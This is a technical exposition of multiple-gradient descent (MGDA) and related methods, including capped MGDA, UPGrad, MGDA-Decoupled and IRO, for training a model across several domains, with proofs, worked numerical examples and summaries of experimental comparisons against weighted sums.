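Write $\theta$ for the vector of the model's parameters and $g_i=\nabla R_i(\theta)$ for the gradient of its risk on domain $i$. If the learner moves from $\theta$ to $\theta-\gamma u$, where the step size $\gamma$ is small, then $R_i$ changes by about $-\gamma\,g_i\cdot u$. The step lowers every risk to first order if $g_i\cdot u>0$ for every $i$. Among directions of at most unit length, MGDA takes the one whose smallest decrease is largest:

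$$\max_{|u|\le1}\ \min_i\ g_i\cdot u.$$

The same problem has a second form, in which the unknowns are weights on the domains:

$$\min_q\Bigl|\sum_i q_i g_i\Bigr|,\qquad q_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i q_i=1.$$

MGDA steps in the direction $-v$, where $v=\sum_iq_ig_i$ is the shortest weighted average of the gradients, called the min-norm direction. The weighted averages of two gradients form a line segment, and those of three form a triangle. In each case, $v$ is the point of the shape nearest the origin.

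Because risk is linear in the distribution, the weights $q_i$ also define a mixture of domains, and $\sum_iq_ig_i$ is the gradient of the ordinary risk on that mixture. Each MGDA step is therefore an ordinary gradient step on a mixture, but the mixture changes from step to step because MGDA always uses the one whose risk has the smallest gradient norm at the current parameters.

The second form is easier to compute. The squared length of the average is $\sum_{i,j}q_iq_j\,g_i\cdot g_j$, so the search for weights needs only the inner products between gradients. For five hospitals there are fifteen of these, even if the model has a billion parameters. Computing a separate gradient for each hospital takes most of the computation.

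### Why the shortest average lowers every risk

Take any gradient $g_i$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1. The point $v+t(g_i-v)$ is also a weighted average of the gradients, so it cannot be shorter than $v$:

$$|v|^2\le|v+t(g_i-v)|^2=|v|^2+2t\,v\cdot(g_i-v)+t^2|g_i-v|^2.$$

Subtracting $|v|^2$, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ go to zero leaves $v\cdot(g_i-v)\ge0$, or

$$v\cdot g_i\ge|v|^2\quad\text{for every } i.$$

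*Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (Chen, 2026) derives the same inequality by treating $v$ as the projection of the origin onto the set of weighted averages. Unless $v$ is zero, a short enough step in the direction $-v$ lowers every risk.

The inequality also shows that the two problems have the same answer. The unit vector $v/|v|$ guarantees a decrease of at least $|v|$ on every risk. For any other $u$ of at most unit length, the smallest of the products $g_i\cdot u$ is no larger than their weighted average, $v\cdot u$, which is at most $|v|$. Since every product $v\cdot g_i$ is at least $|v|^2$ and their weighted average equals $|v|^2$, every gradient with positive weight has $v\cdot g_i=|v|^2$. MGDA therefore lowers the risks with positive weight at equal rates, and any other risk at least as fast.

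How short the step must be depends on how quickly the gradients change. Suppose that moving the parameters by some distance changes each $g_i$ by at most $L$ times that distance. Then

$$R_i(\theta-\gamma v)\le R_i(\theta)-\gamma\,v\cdot g_i+\frac{L\gamma^2}{2}|v|^2\le R_i(\theta)-\gamma\Bigl(1-\frac{L\gamma}{2}\Bigr)|v|^2,$$

so any step size below $2/L$ lowers every risk. With $\gamma=1/L$, each step lowers each risk by at least $|v|^2/2L$. If the loss is never negative, the risk has only $R_i(\theta_0)$ to lose from the starting point $\theta_0$, so within $T$ steps $|v|$ must at some point be as small as $\sqrt{2L\,R_i(\theta_0)/T}$.

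Other methods share this rate with MGDA. A direction conflicts with a gradient if their inner product is negative, so that a step against the direction raises the corresponding risk. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, prove a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ for any method whose direction is a weighted average of the gradients and conflicts with none of them. In general, no method can improve on that rate, even with a single risk.

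### An example with two gradients

Let $g_1=(2,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$. Their inner product is $-2$, so a step that follows one gradient alone raises the other risk. Setting the derivative of $|q_1g_1+(1-q_1)g_2|^2$ to zero gives

$$q_1=\frac{|g_2|^2-g_1\cdot g_2}{|g_1-g_2|^2}=\frac{2+2}{10}=0.4,$$

and therefore $q_2=0.6$ and $v=0.4\,(2,0)+0.6\,(-1,1)=(0.2,0.6)$. (If the formula gave a number outside the range from 0 to 1, $v$ would simply be the shorter of the two gradients.) The products are $v\cdot g_1=0.4$ and $v\cdot g_2=-0.2+0.6=0.4$, both equal to $|v|^2$. A step of size $\gamma$ lowers each risk by about $0.4\gamma$.

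Following $g_1$ alone lowers $R_1$ by $4\gamma$ but raises $R_2$ by $2\gamma$. The plain average, $(0.5,0.5)$, lowers $R_1$ by $\gamma$ and leaves $R_2$ unchanged to first order, because $(0.5,0.5)\cdot(-1,1)=0$. If $R_2$ is convex, it lies above its tangent, so this step cannot lower $R_2$ and will usually raise it slightly.

### Where MGDA stops

MGDA stops when $v=0$, which means some weighted average of the gradients is zero. Such a point is called Pareto stationary. Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, because otherwise a short step against $v$ would lower every risk. The converse holds only under further conditions, such as strict convexity.

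Many points can be Pareto stationary, and MGDA can stop at any of them. The two risks from the earlier example, $R_1=\theta^2$ and $R_2=4(\theta-2)^2+1.25$, have gradients $2\theta$ and $8(\theta-2)$. Between 0 and 2 these gradients have opposite signs, so some weighted average of them is zero. If training starts anywhere in that interval, MGDA leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

Suppose training starts at $\theta=5$, where the gradients are 10 and 24. Their shortest weighted average is 10, which puts all the weight on the first risk. Below $\theta=8/3$ the second gradient is shorter, so all the weight moves to the second risk. That gradient shrinks to zero as $\theta$ approaches 2, so small steps converge to $\theta=2$, where $R_1=4$ and $R_2=1.25$. If training starts at $\theta=-1$ instead, the first gradient is always shorter, and small steps converge to $\theta=0$, where $R_1=0$ and $R_2=17.25$.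 Minimizing the worst-case risk would give $\theta=1.5$, where both risks are 2.25.

The step size also affects where training stops. With $\gamma=0.2$, which is still small enough to lower both risks at every step, training from $\theta=5$ goes to 3 and then to 1.8, where it stops. The final model therefore depends on the data and also on the starting weights and step size, neither of which is based on anyone's view about which hospital matters more.

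When the risks are not convex, MGDA can also stop at a model that another method beats on every measure. Hu and colleagues trained a network to predict people's incomes from the Adult dataset, with three objectives: the prediction loss and two measures of the gap in error rates between groups. MGDA reached an accuracy of 75.7%, with gaps of 61.0% and 7.6%. DualProj, which starts from the plain average of the gradients and makes the smallest change that removes all conflict, reached 79.0%, with gaps of 54.0% and 6.2%. Training used a loss in place of accuracy and smoothed versions of the gaps, so these figures are not quite the quantities that training minimised. They are averages over four runs, though, and the differences between the methods are several times the spread between runs.

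### Noise from minibatches

Computing each gradient $g_i$ on the whole training set at every step would take too long, so practitioners estimate it from a minibatch, a small random sample of examples. Each estimate is right on average, but the direction that MGDA computes from these estimates generally isn't.

Suppose the model has one parameter and two risks. In every minibatch $g_2=1$, while $g_1$ is 3 or $-1$ with equal probability, so its true value is 1 and the true $v$ is 1. When $g_1=3$, the shortest weighted average of the two gradients is 1. When $g_1=-1$, zero lies between them, so MGDA doesn't move. The average step is therefore 0.5, half the correct value. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel because the weights depend nonlinearly on the gradients. Averaging 100 such draws in each minibatch raises the average step to about 0.92.

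With more parameters, small errors can also turn the direction. The shortest average of the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$ is $v=(1,0)$. Changing the second gradient to $(0.99,0.1)$, a shift of 0.01, moves $v$ to about $(0.99,0.10)$, roughly ten times as far. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update*, prove that in general an error of size $\varepsilon$ in gradients of bounded length can move the direction by an amount proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and that no better bound holds for all gradients. With two domains, the direction is most sensitive when the gradients nearly coincide, and it moves at most in proportion to the error when they are clearly different.

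The length of $v$ is much steadier than its direction. In the example it falls only from 1 to 0.995. Chen uses this fact to improve the known convergence rate. The length $|v|$ never changes by more than the error in the matrix of gradients, and $|v|$ is exactly the quantity that must reach zero at a Pareto stationary point. For a constant step size $\gamma\le1/(2L)$ and minibatches of size $B_t$, the resulting bound is

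$$\mathbb E\,|v|^2\le\frac{8\,(R_i(\theta_0)-\inf R_i)}{\gamma T}+(4+2d)\,\sigma^2\,\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac1{B_t}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of domains, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of a gradient computed from one example, and $v$ is the min-norm direction on the full training set, computed at a point that the algorithm picks at random from the run. The last point of the run has no guarantee. The proof assumes that the loss on every example is smooth, that the training risks are bounded below, and that the minibatches are random samples with replacement. An earlier analysis from 2024 also required bounded gradients.

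If the minibatch size stays fixed at $B$, the second term never falls below $(4+2d)\sigma^2/B$. If the minibatches grow in proportion to the number of steps, the whole bound falls as $1/T$, up to a logarithmic factor. The 2024 analysis gave only $T^{-1/4}$ for growing minibatches. ChatGPT produced the initial strategy for the new proof in response to a homework prompt, and Chen verified and reorganised the argument.

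Part of the gain disappears if we count examples instead of steps. When the minibatches grow linearly, $T$ steps use a number of examples proportional to $T^2$, so with $N$ examples the bound on $|v|^2$ falls roughly as $N^{-1/2}$. Chen also analyses versions of two momentum methods, MoCo and MoCo+, which smooth the gradient estimates over successive steps and keep the minibatch size constant. Their bounds fall as $T^{-1/2}$ and, up to logarithms, $T^{-2/3}$. Since $N$ is proportional to $T$ for these methods, the bounds fall at the same rates in $N$, so for a given number of examples MoCo's rate matches that of the growing minibatches and MoCo+'s is better.

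Huang and Chen propose a different method, MoRe, which measures at each step how far the gradients are from being redundant. For two domains, this depends on the distance between the gradients. If they are too close, MoRe skips the search for weights and uses fixed ones. With two domains little is lost, because nearly identical gradients have no real conflict to resolve. With growing minibatches, MoRe also has a rate of $1/T$, up to logarithms. For two risks with bounded gradients, Huang and Chen also show that the average step approaches the true MGDA direction, with a squared distance that falls as $t^{-1/2}$ if the threshold for switching to fixed weights shrinks at that rate.

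The $1/T$ rate holds for any threshold, including one so high that MoRe uses fixed weights at every step and reduces to ordinary gradient descent on a weighted sum. Fast convergence to Pareto stationarity is therefore not evidence that adapting the weights helps.

### Sensitivity to scale

MGDA uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients, so it tends to put most of the weight on short gradients. In the two-gradient example, suppose we measure $R_2$ in units one tenth the size, which makes $g_2$ ten times longer. The weights become about 0.90 and 0.10, and $v$ becomes $(0.82,0.98)$. A step now lowers $R_1$ by $1.64\gamma$ and $R_2$, in the original units, by only $0.16\gamma$. Before the change of units, the two risks fell at the same rate, but now $R_1$ falls ten times as fast as $R_2$.

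Hospitals that use the same loss function have risks in the same units, but the gradients of those risks can still differ greatly in length. In the worst case, one risk has reached its minimum. Its gradient is zero, so $v$ is zero, and MGDA stops even if another risk could fall a long way without the first one rising.

*MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) demonstrates this with two risks that are both zero at the point $(0,1)$. One risk is the squared distance from that point. The other is zero on the unit circle and rises steeply on either side of it. Starting from $(0.8,-0.2)$, MGDA moves to the circle and stalls there, because every point on the circle is Pareto stationary. Gradient descent on the equally weighted average gets within 0.01 of the shared minimum in 1,201 steps, and MGDA with every gradient rescaled to unit length does so in 319.

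The method that Vári-Kakas and colleagues propose, MGDA-Decoupled, takes 265. It divides each gradient by its current risk before choosing the weights,

$$\min_q\Bigl|\sum_iq_i\,\frac{g_i}{R_i}\Bigr|,$$

and then applies those weights to the original gradients. If the lowest achievable risk is near zero, $R_i/|g_i|$ gives a rough estimate of the distance to the minimum, so the method favours risks that still have far to go. A hospital with noisy labels breaks this assumption. Its risk stays high however good the model is, and the method would keep treating it as unfinished.

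MGDA-Decoupled also gives up MGDA's guarantee, because it chooses weights for the rescaled gradients but applies them to the original ones. Its step may therefore not be a shared descent direction, although Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe it as one. With $g_1=(2,0)$, $g_2=(-1,1)$ and risks of 1 and 10, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95. The combined gradient is then about $(-0.85,0.95)$, and stepping against it raises the first risk by about $1.7\gamma$. Applying the same weights to the rescaled gradients would have lowered both risks.

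Vári-Kakas and colleagues ran their main test on language models, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each, rated for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. For each quality, one objective trained the model to favour the higher-rated answer in a pair. They fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and gave them test prompts. GPT-4o then compared their answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

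MGDA-Decoupled raised Gemma's overall score by 2.3 points from 13.8, and it was the only method with a statistically significant gain over the starting model. On each of the four qualities, it beat equal weights by only 0.3 to 0.7 points. It raised Qwen's overall score by 4.7 points from $-64.1$. MGDA with unit-length gradients raised that score by 4.1 points but did better on three of the four qualities. The significance tests compare each method with the starting model, not with equal weights, and the comparison does not include fixed weights tuned for the task. Vári-Kakas and colleagues attribute part of the success to the four objectives having the same form, which makes their losses comparable. They expect larger gains where the objectives conflict more.

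### Projecting and capping

Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, place MGDA in a family of methods called Jacobian descent, which compute each step from the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients. The methods differ only in how they combine the gradients. Their rule, UPGrad, replaces each gradient with the nearest vector that conflicts with none of the gradients, then averages the results. In the two-gradient example, a vector conflicts with neither gradient if its first coordinate is at least zero and its second is at least as large as the first. The nearest such vector to $(2,0)$ is $(1,1)$, and the nearest to $(-1,1)$ is $(0,1)$, so UPGrad uses their average, $(0.5,1)$.

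Under UPGrad, a gradient's contribution shrinks in proportion to its length, so a risk that has reached its minimum contributes nothing and doesn't stop the others from falling. For smooth, convex risks, Quinton and Rey prove that the risks converge to those of a Pareto optimal model, a stronger result than convergence to a stationary point. Besides some standard conditions, the proof assumes that the weights UPGrad puts on the gradients stay bounded during training, which nobody can check in advance. UPGrad is no better than MGDA at choosing among optimal models. In the two-risk example, it also stops at any point strictly between 0 and 2.

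Quinton and Rey tested the method in an extreme case, treating each training example as a separate objective. On small sets of 1,024 images, UPGrad lowered the average training loss faster than gradient descent on that average did. MGDA did poorly, and they attributed this to its sensitivity to small gradients, because a single example that the network already classifies well can bring the step close to zero. The experiments measured only how fast the networks fitted the training images, not how they performed on new ones.

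Hu and colleagues change the weights instead. MGDA maximises the smallest first-order decrease. They replace this worst-case criterion with CVaR, the average over the worst share of the decreases. This caps the weights at $1/(d(1-\lambda))$, the same cap as when CVaR is applied to the risks themselves. The method therefore ranges from the plain average at $\lambda=0$ to MGDA at $\lambda=1-1/d$ and above.

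The cap protects against a single bad domain. Hu and colleagues simulated ten clients training a shared image classifier, with an attacker who submitted one client's gradient, reversed and with noise added. MGDA put a weight of nearly one half on each of the two opposed gradients, so they almost cancelled and training became very slow. Capped MGDA reached much higher accuracy for the clients, and without the attacker the two methods performed about equally. A hospital that had swapped its labels by mistake would affect MGDA similarly.

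In return, capped MGDA may take steps that raise some risks. It still converges to Pareto stationary points, but only to those where weights within the cap cancel the gradients. In the two-risk example, with each weight capped at 0.6, training stops only when $\theta$ is between about 1.45 and 1.71. From $\theta=5$, small steps approach 1.71, and from $\theta=-1$ they approach 1.45. The starting point matters much less than it does under MGDA, where the corresponding endpoints are 2 and 0. But the second risk rises as $\theta$ moves from 2 down to 1.71, whereas MGDA would have stopped at 2.

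The table compares the methods on $g_1=(2,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$. It gives the first-order change in each risk per unit of distance moved, so that the directions are comparable.

| Method | Direction | Change in $R_1$ | Change in $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient only | (2, 0) | −2.00 | +1.00 |
| Plain average | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.41 | 0 |
| Capped MGDA, weights at most 0.55 | (0.35, 0.55) | −1.07 | −0.31 |
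| UPGrad | (0.5, 1) | −0.89 | −0.45 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.6) | −0.63 | −0.63 |

MGDA has the best guaranteed decrease, but the plain average, capped MGDA and UPGrad all lower the two risks by more in total. The capped step lowers both risks here, but if $g_1$ were $(3,0)$, the same cap would make it raise the second risk.

### Whether a weighted sum does as well

All these methods need a separate gradient for every risk, while gradient descent on a sum of risks needs only the gradient of the sum. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the extra computation improves results for networks trained on several tasks at once, including recognising pairs of digits, labelling 40 attributes of faces, interpreting street scenes and controlling a simulated robot. No specialised method, MGDA included, consistently beat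 the plain sum when training on the sum included standard protections against overfitting. On 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, and one with MGDA took more than a week.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured the specialised methods because those methods reduce overfitting. Any point where the gradient of the sum is zero is Pareto stationary, but many other Pareto stationary points exist, so MGDA can stop well before the sum reaches its minimum. In the face experiment without regularisation, MGDA did stop early, with a higher training loss than minimising the plain sum gave. Stopping early often helps on new data, but other ways to do it take less computation. Kurin and colleagues offer reduced overfitting only as a partial explanation, and they don't rule out settings where the plain sum does worse.

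*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of fixed weights, not just equal ones, in models that translate from English into two languages. For French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90% traced out a curve of trade-offs between the languages. MGDA and four other specialised methods all gave results on that curve, and in most runs their weights barely changed during training. For French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, fixed weights near 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results in both languages. The specialised methods kept their weights nearly equal and did markedly worse.

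MGDA also cut training speed from 11.5 steps a second to 4.8. With fixed weights, Xin and colleagues could train a model four times as deep at 5.5 steps a second, and the deeper model improved the whole curve. They found that changing a coarse grid of learning rates altered the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore appear better just because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the baseline.

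Theory supports this objection when all the risks are convex, because every Pareto optimal model then minimises some weighted sum of them. Without convexity, minimising a weighted sum can miss some Pareto optimal models, such as the earlier one with risks of (0.6, 0.6) when its rivals have (0, 1) and (1, 0). The translation results contain no evidence that this mattered.

Equal weights fell behind in some later tests. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) had a network classify one of two overlapping digits and redraw the other, and most of the specialised methods beat equal weights. When the network had to classify both digits instead, the two approaches performed about the same. On street scenes, they were about equal with two tasks and seven classes of object, but the specialised methods did better with three tasks and nineteen classes. Their advantage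 was larger on problems where the tasks' gradients pointed further away from their average. These results are little evidence for MGDA itself, which Gama and Grassi dropped after the first round of tests. Well-chosen fixed weights also remained competitive.

A better argument for MGDA is the number of training runs needed to find those weights. With two domains, trying every division of the weight in steps of 10% takes 11 runs. With ten domains it takes 92,378. Nobody would try them all in practice. *AutoScale* (2025) examines a possible shortcut by comparing good and bad sets of fixed weights on measures such as how balanced the gradients are and how much they conflict. But even a search with few runs ends with a choice between trade-offs. MGDA avoids that choice only because the trade-off it reaches depends on the starting point.

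Most of this evidence comes from training on different tasks rather than on the same task in different places. Gradients for one task at several hospitals may agree more often than gradients for segmentation and depth estimation, which would favour the plain sum. Huang and Chen report one comparison that is closer to training across domains. It uses Office-Home, which contains images of everyday objects in four styles, from clip art to photographs. Test accuracy averaged over the styles was 76.6% with fixed weights, 76.7% with minibatch MGDA and 74.7% with deterministic MGDA. The fixed-weight results varied more between runs, with standard deviations of 2.0 to 3.8 points across styles.

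With exact gradients and small enough steps, MGDA guarantees that no training risk rises above its starting value, which a weighted sum cannot do. This matters to a company updating a model that hospitals already use, if it has promised that no hospital will end up worse off. In the two-risk example, suppose the current model is at $\theta=0.5$, with risks of 0.25 and 10.25. MGDA would leave the model there, while equal weights would move it to $\theta=1.6$, cutting the second risk to 1.89 but raising the first to 2.56.

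## Extending the step to infinitely many distributions

MGDA works on a finite list of risks. If an operator can set the CVaR level $\lambda$ anywhere between 0 and 1, the learner has a continuum of objectives, one for every level. IRO keeps all of these objectives and replaces MGDA's weights with a probability distribution over $\lambda$. Two methods from 2026 avoid the continuum by training only on the lower and upper ends of a range of risks.

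### Augmented models

If the model itself does not depend on $\lambda$, the continuum reduces to a finite list. Write $M_k$ for the average of the model's $k$ highest risks on $d$ domains. CVaR at level $1-k/d$ is exactly $M_k$, and at any level between two of these it is a weighted average of the neighbouring values. With ten domains and $\lambda=0.75$, the weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on the three highest risks give

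$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.75}=0.6\,M_3+0.4\,M_2.$$

The gradients combine in the same way as long as no two risks are equal, so MGDA on $M_1,\dots,M_d$ finds the same step as a search over every $\lambda$.

IRO trains an augmented model $h(x,\lambda)$, whose predictions change with the operator's setting $\lambda$. The model therefore has a different risk profile at each level. Its objective at $\lambda=0.75$ depends on its predictions at 0.75, which may differ slightly from those at 0.74, so the objectives at a finite list of levels don't determine the objectives at the others.

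Singh and colleagues build augmented models in two ways. A hypernetwork is a small network that takes $\lambda$ as its input and outputs the weights of the main network. If $g_w$ is the hypernetwork and $f_\theta$ the main network with weights $\theta$, then

$$h(x,\lambda)=f_{g_w(\lambda)}(x).$$

This suits small models, such as a linear one with a single slope, because the hypernetwork has to produce every weight. A single layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 of them. For networks with several layers, Singh and colleagues instead use FiLM layers, which multiply each unit's activation by one number and add another, both depending on $\lambda$. This takes only 512 numbers for the same layer. The operator's setting can then strengthen or suppress a feature such as colour, but the features are the same at every setting.

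An augmented model also shares data between levels. In the bike-rental data, the four seasons of the first year are the training domains, so every objective from $\lambda=0.75$ upwards depends only on the season with the highest risk. A separate model for one of those levels would learn from that season alone. Singh and colleagues argue that an augmented model can also use data from nearby levels because its predictions vary smoothly with $\lambda$. This smoothness is a disadvantage when the best model changes abruptly. They designed their simulated data to test this case, and each domain's true slope is equally likely to be near 1 or near $-1$.

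### A distribution in place of weights

Write $\xi$ for all the parameters of the augmented model, including those of the hypernetwork or the FiLM layers, and $v_\lambda$ for the gradient of its CVaR at level $\lambda$. For a distribution $Q$ over levels, the average objective and its gradient are

$$J_Q(\xi)=\mathbb E_{\lambda\sim Q}\bigl[\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda(R_1(h_\xi(\cdot,\lambda)),\dots,R_d(h_\xi(\cdot,\lambda)))\bigr],\qquad \nabla J_Q=\mathbb E_{\lambda\sim Q}[v_\lambda].$$

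At each training step, IRO searches for the distribution $Q^*$ that minimizes $|\nabla J_Q|$, then takes a step in the direction $-v$, where $v=\nabla J_{Q^*}$. The proof for finitely many risks still works when mixtures of $Q^*$ and other distributions replace the weighted averages of gradients. It shows that $v\cdot v_\lambda\ge|v|^2$ for every level $\lambda$.

If the gradients change continuously with $\lambda$ and their shortest average is not zero, a theorem of Carathéodory implies that the ideal $Q^*$ can put all its weight on at most $p$ levels, where $p$ is the number of model parameters. With two parameters, for example, $Q^*$ can be a pair of spikes.

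### One iteration

In each iteration, the learner first draws $m$ levels from the current $Q$. For each level, it runs the network with that value of $\lambda$ on a minibatch from each domain, which gives $d$ estimated risks. It sorts these risks, combines them by CVaR at the same level and computes the gradient of the result. The learner then searches for a $Q$ that shortens the average gradient, draws new levels from the fitted $Q$, averages their gradients and takes a step in the opposite direction to that average. Training should stop when the average is shorter than a chosen threshold, but the published pseudocode reverses the inequality.

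The earlier example had risks $R_1=\theta^2$ and $R_2=4(\theta-2)^2+1.25$. Let the augmented model be $\theta(\lambda)=a+b\lambda$, starting from $a=2$ and $b=0$, and suppose the learner draws the levels 0, 1/4 and 1/2. The risks are 4 and 1.25 at every level because the model doesn't yet depend on $\lambda$. The table shows the gradients with respect to $(a,b)$ and the effect of one step.

| Level $\lambda$ | CVaR before | Gradient $v_\lambda$ | CVaR after one step |
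|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.63 | (2, 0) | 2.33 |
| 1/4 | 3.08 | (2.67, 0.67) | 2.63 |
| 1/2 | 4.00 | (4, 2) | 3.24 |

The shortest weighted average is $(2,0)$, so $Q$ puts all its weight on $\lambda=0$. A step of size 0.1 lowers $a$ to 1.8 and leaves $b$ at 0, and CVaR falls at all three levels.

Further steps bring $a$ to 1.7, 1.65 and so on towards 1.6, which minimises the average risk. At $a=1.6$ the gradient for $\lambda=0$ is zero, so IRO stops with $b$ still at 0. The operator then gets $\theta=1.6$ at every setting, although 1.5 is better for every level above 1/8. The model $1.6-0.1\lambda$ would be just as good at level 0 and better at all the others. MGDA has the same weakness, but it matters more here because any one of infinitely many levels can reach its minimum first. A large network trained on noisy minibatches rarely has a gradient of exactly zero, but its training can still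 slow down in the same way when the gradient at some level becomes very small.

### Fitting the distribution

A computer cannot search over every distribution on $[0,1]$, so Singh and colleagues restrict the search to Beta distributions, which have two positive parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The density can be flat ($\alpha=\beta=1$), have a single peak, rise towards one end, or rise towards both.

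The random draws themselves depend on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which makes it hard to see how changing the parameters would change the average gradient. The solution is to draw a number $u$ uniformly from $[0,1]$ and set $\lambda=F^{-1}_{\alpha,\beta}(u)$, where $F_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function, the probability of a draw at or below a given level. With $u$ held fixed, a small change in $\alpha$ moves $\lambda$ slightly. Singh and colleagues estimate this movement by adding $10^{-6}$ to $\alpha$ and computing $F^{-1}$ again. If $V$ is the average gradient over the $m$ draws, the chain rule gives

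$$\frac{\partial |V|^2}{\partial\alpha}=\frac2m\sum_{j=1}^m V\cdot\frac{\partial v_\lambda}{\partial\lambda}\bigg|_{\lambda_j}\frac{\partial\lambda_j}{\partial\alpha},$$

and likewise for $\beta$. The middle factor is a second derivative of the network's loss, which takes more computation than an ordinary gradient.

By the paper's estimate, the extra computation grows in proportion to $m$, while the sampling error falls only as $1/\sqrt m$, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. With ten domains and 16 draws, the learner computes 160 risks for each estimate of the average gradient, and it repeats this estimate throughout fitting, with fresh draws each time. Singh and colleagues suggest quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spaces the draws evenly instead of at random. This should help because $\lambda$ is a single number, and evenly spaced points average a smooth function of one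 variable much more accurately than random ones.

Using few draws also distorts the choice of $Q$. Suppose low levels have the gradient $(2,0)$ and high levels have $(-1,1)$, the pair from the earlier example, and let $q$ be the probability that $Q$ gives to low levels. The exact method picks $q=0.4$. But the squared length of an average over $m$ independent draws has the expected value

$$\mathbb E\,|V|^2=|\nabla J_Q|^2+\frac{10\,q(1-q)}{m}.$$

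The second term is the variance of the average, so minimising the sum favours a $Q$ that concentrates on one kind of gradient. With two draws, the minimum is at $q=0.3$, where the expected gradient is $(-0.1,0.7)$. Stepping against this gradient with step size $\gamma$ raises the objective at low levels by $0.2\gamma$. With ten draws, the minimum is at $q=0.39$, and the step lowers both objectives.

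### The Beta shortcut

A second problem is that the proof that the step lowers every objective requires mixing distributions, and a mixture of two Beta distributions is generally not a Beta distribution. For example, an equal mixture of one concentrated near 0.2 and one near 0.8 has two peaks inside the interval, which no Beta distribution has. Taking more draws does not fix this. The theorem therefore covers an ideal search over all distributions, but the implementation searches only Beta distributions, where the proof does not apply.

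Restricting the weights to Beta distributions can make the step harmful. Suppose the gradient is $(2,0)$ for levels in the first quarter of the interval, $(-1,1)$ in the third quarter, and $(0,10)$ in the second and fourth. The distribution with the shortest average gradient puts 0.4 of its weight on the first quarter and 0.6 on the third. The average is $v=(0.2,0.6)$, and stepping against it lowers the objective at every level. A Beta distribution cannot cover the first and third quarters while skipping the second, where the gradients are long. The shortest average it can approach is $(-1,1)$, by concentrating on the third quarter. Stepping against that average raises every objective in the first quarter by $2\gamma$.

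The sudden jumps between quarters keep the arithmetic simple, and short smooth transitions would lead to nearly the same step. But the gradients do have to vary in a complicated way for the shortcut to lose anything. If each component of $v_\lambda$ were a quadratic function of $\lambda$, the average would depend only on the mean and variance of $Q$. Beta distributions can match, or come arbitrarily close to, every mean and variance possible on $[0,1]$, so the shortcut would lose nothing. The learner could check how the gradients of a real augmented model vary by computing $v\cdot v_\lambda$ at a few dozen levels during training and looking for negative values, but Singh and colleagues report no such check.

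Ordinary MGDA on a fixed grid of levels would avoid the problem. With $m$ evenly spaced levels, every $\lambda$ is within $1/(2m)$ of one on the grid. If $v_\lambda$ changes by at most $G$ times the change in $\lambda$, then

$$v\cdot v_\lambda\ge|v|^2-\frac{G\,|v|}{2m},$$

so the step lowers the objective at every level, including those off the grid, when $m>G/(2|v|)$. The required grid becomes finer as $v$ shrinks towards the end of training. The assumption also fails where two domains change places in the order of risks, because the gradient of CVaR can jump there. A grid still guarantees a decrease at the levels it contains, which a fitted Beta distribution does not.

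### Keeping the distribution fixed

Augmented models are older than IRO. Brault, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Infinite Task Learning in RKHSs*, learned a function whose output is itself a function of a setting in the loss. One of their applications is quantile regression. To predict the value that an outcome stays below with probability $\tau$, a model can minimise the loss

$$\ell_\tau(y,\hat y)=\max\{\tau(y-\hat y),\ (\tau-1)(y-\hat y)\}.$$

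At $\tau=0.9$, the loss penalises predicting too low nine times as heavily as predicting too high by the same amount. Each $\tau$ defines a separate task, and infinite task learning trains one model for all of them. Brault and colleagues use kernels, functions that measure how similar two inputs are, to control how the predictions vary with settings such as $\tau$. They also applied the method to classification that penalises some errors more than others, and proved generalisation guarantees. *You Only Train Once* (Dosovitskiy and Djolonga, 2020) extended the idea to deep networks that take the loss settings as an input.

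Singh and colleagues describe both methods as training with a fixed distribution over the settings, such as a uniform one. IRO uses the same kind of model but chooses the distribution again at every step. Its fitting procedure starts from $\alpha=\beta=1$, the uniform distribution, so without fitting, IRO would be infinite task learning with a uniform prior.

A fixed $Q$ requires much less computation, because a single draw of $\lambda$ at each step gives an unbiased gradient and $Q$ doesn't have to be fitted. Training with a fixed $Q$ also doesn't stall when one level reaches its minimum. In the example with $\theta(\lambda)=a+b\lambda$, the uniform average still has a non-zero gradient at $a=1.6$ and $b=0$, so training would continue and make the model depend on $\lambda$. The first such step would raise the average risk slightly, which is the kind of trade-off IRO is designed to avoid.

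The ideal form of IRO has a clear advantage over a uniform prior because its result depends only on the set of gradients, not on how the levels are labelled. Labelling them by the cap on the domain weights instead of by $\lambda$, for instance, changes a uniform prior but not IRO's result. The Beta shortcut loses this advantage, because a distribution can belong to the Beta family under one labelling and not under another.

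The two methods also tend to suit different operators. For a given model, CVaR never falls as $\lambda$ rises, and objectives at high $\lambda$ often have longer gradients. When they do, these gradients dominate a uniform average, while the min-norm rule puts its weight on the short gradients at low $\lambda$, as it did in the table. This fits the simulated results of Singh and colleagues, in which the uniform prior did better than IRO at high $\lambda$ and worse at most other values.

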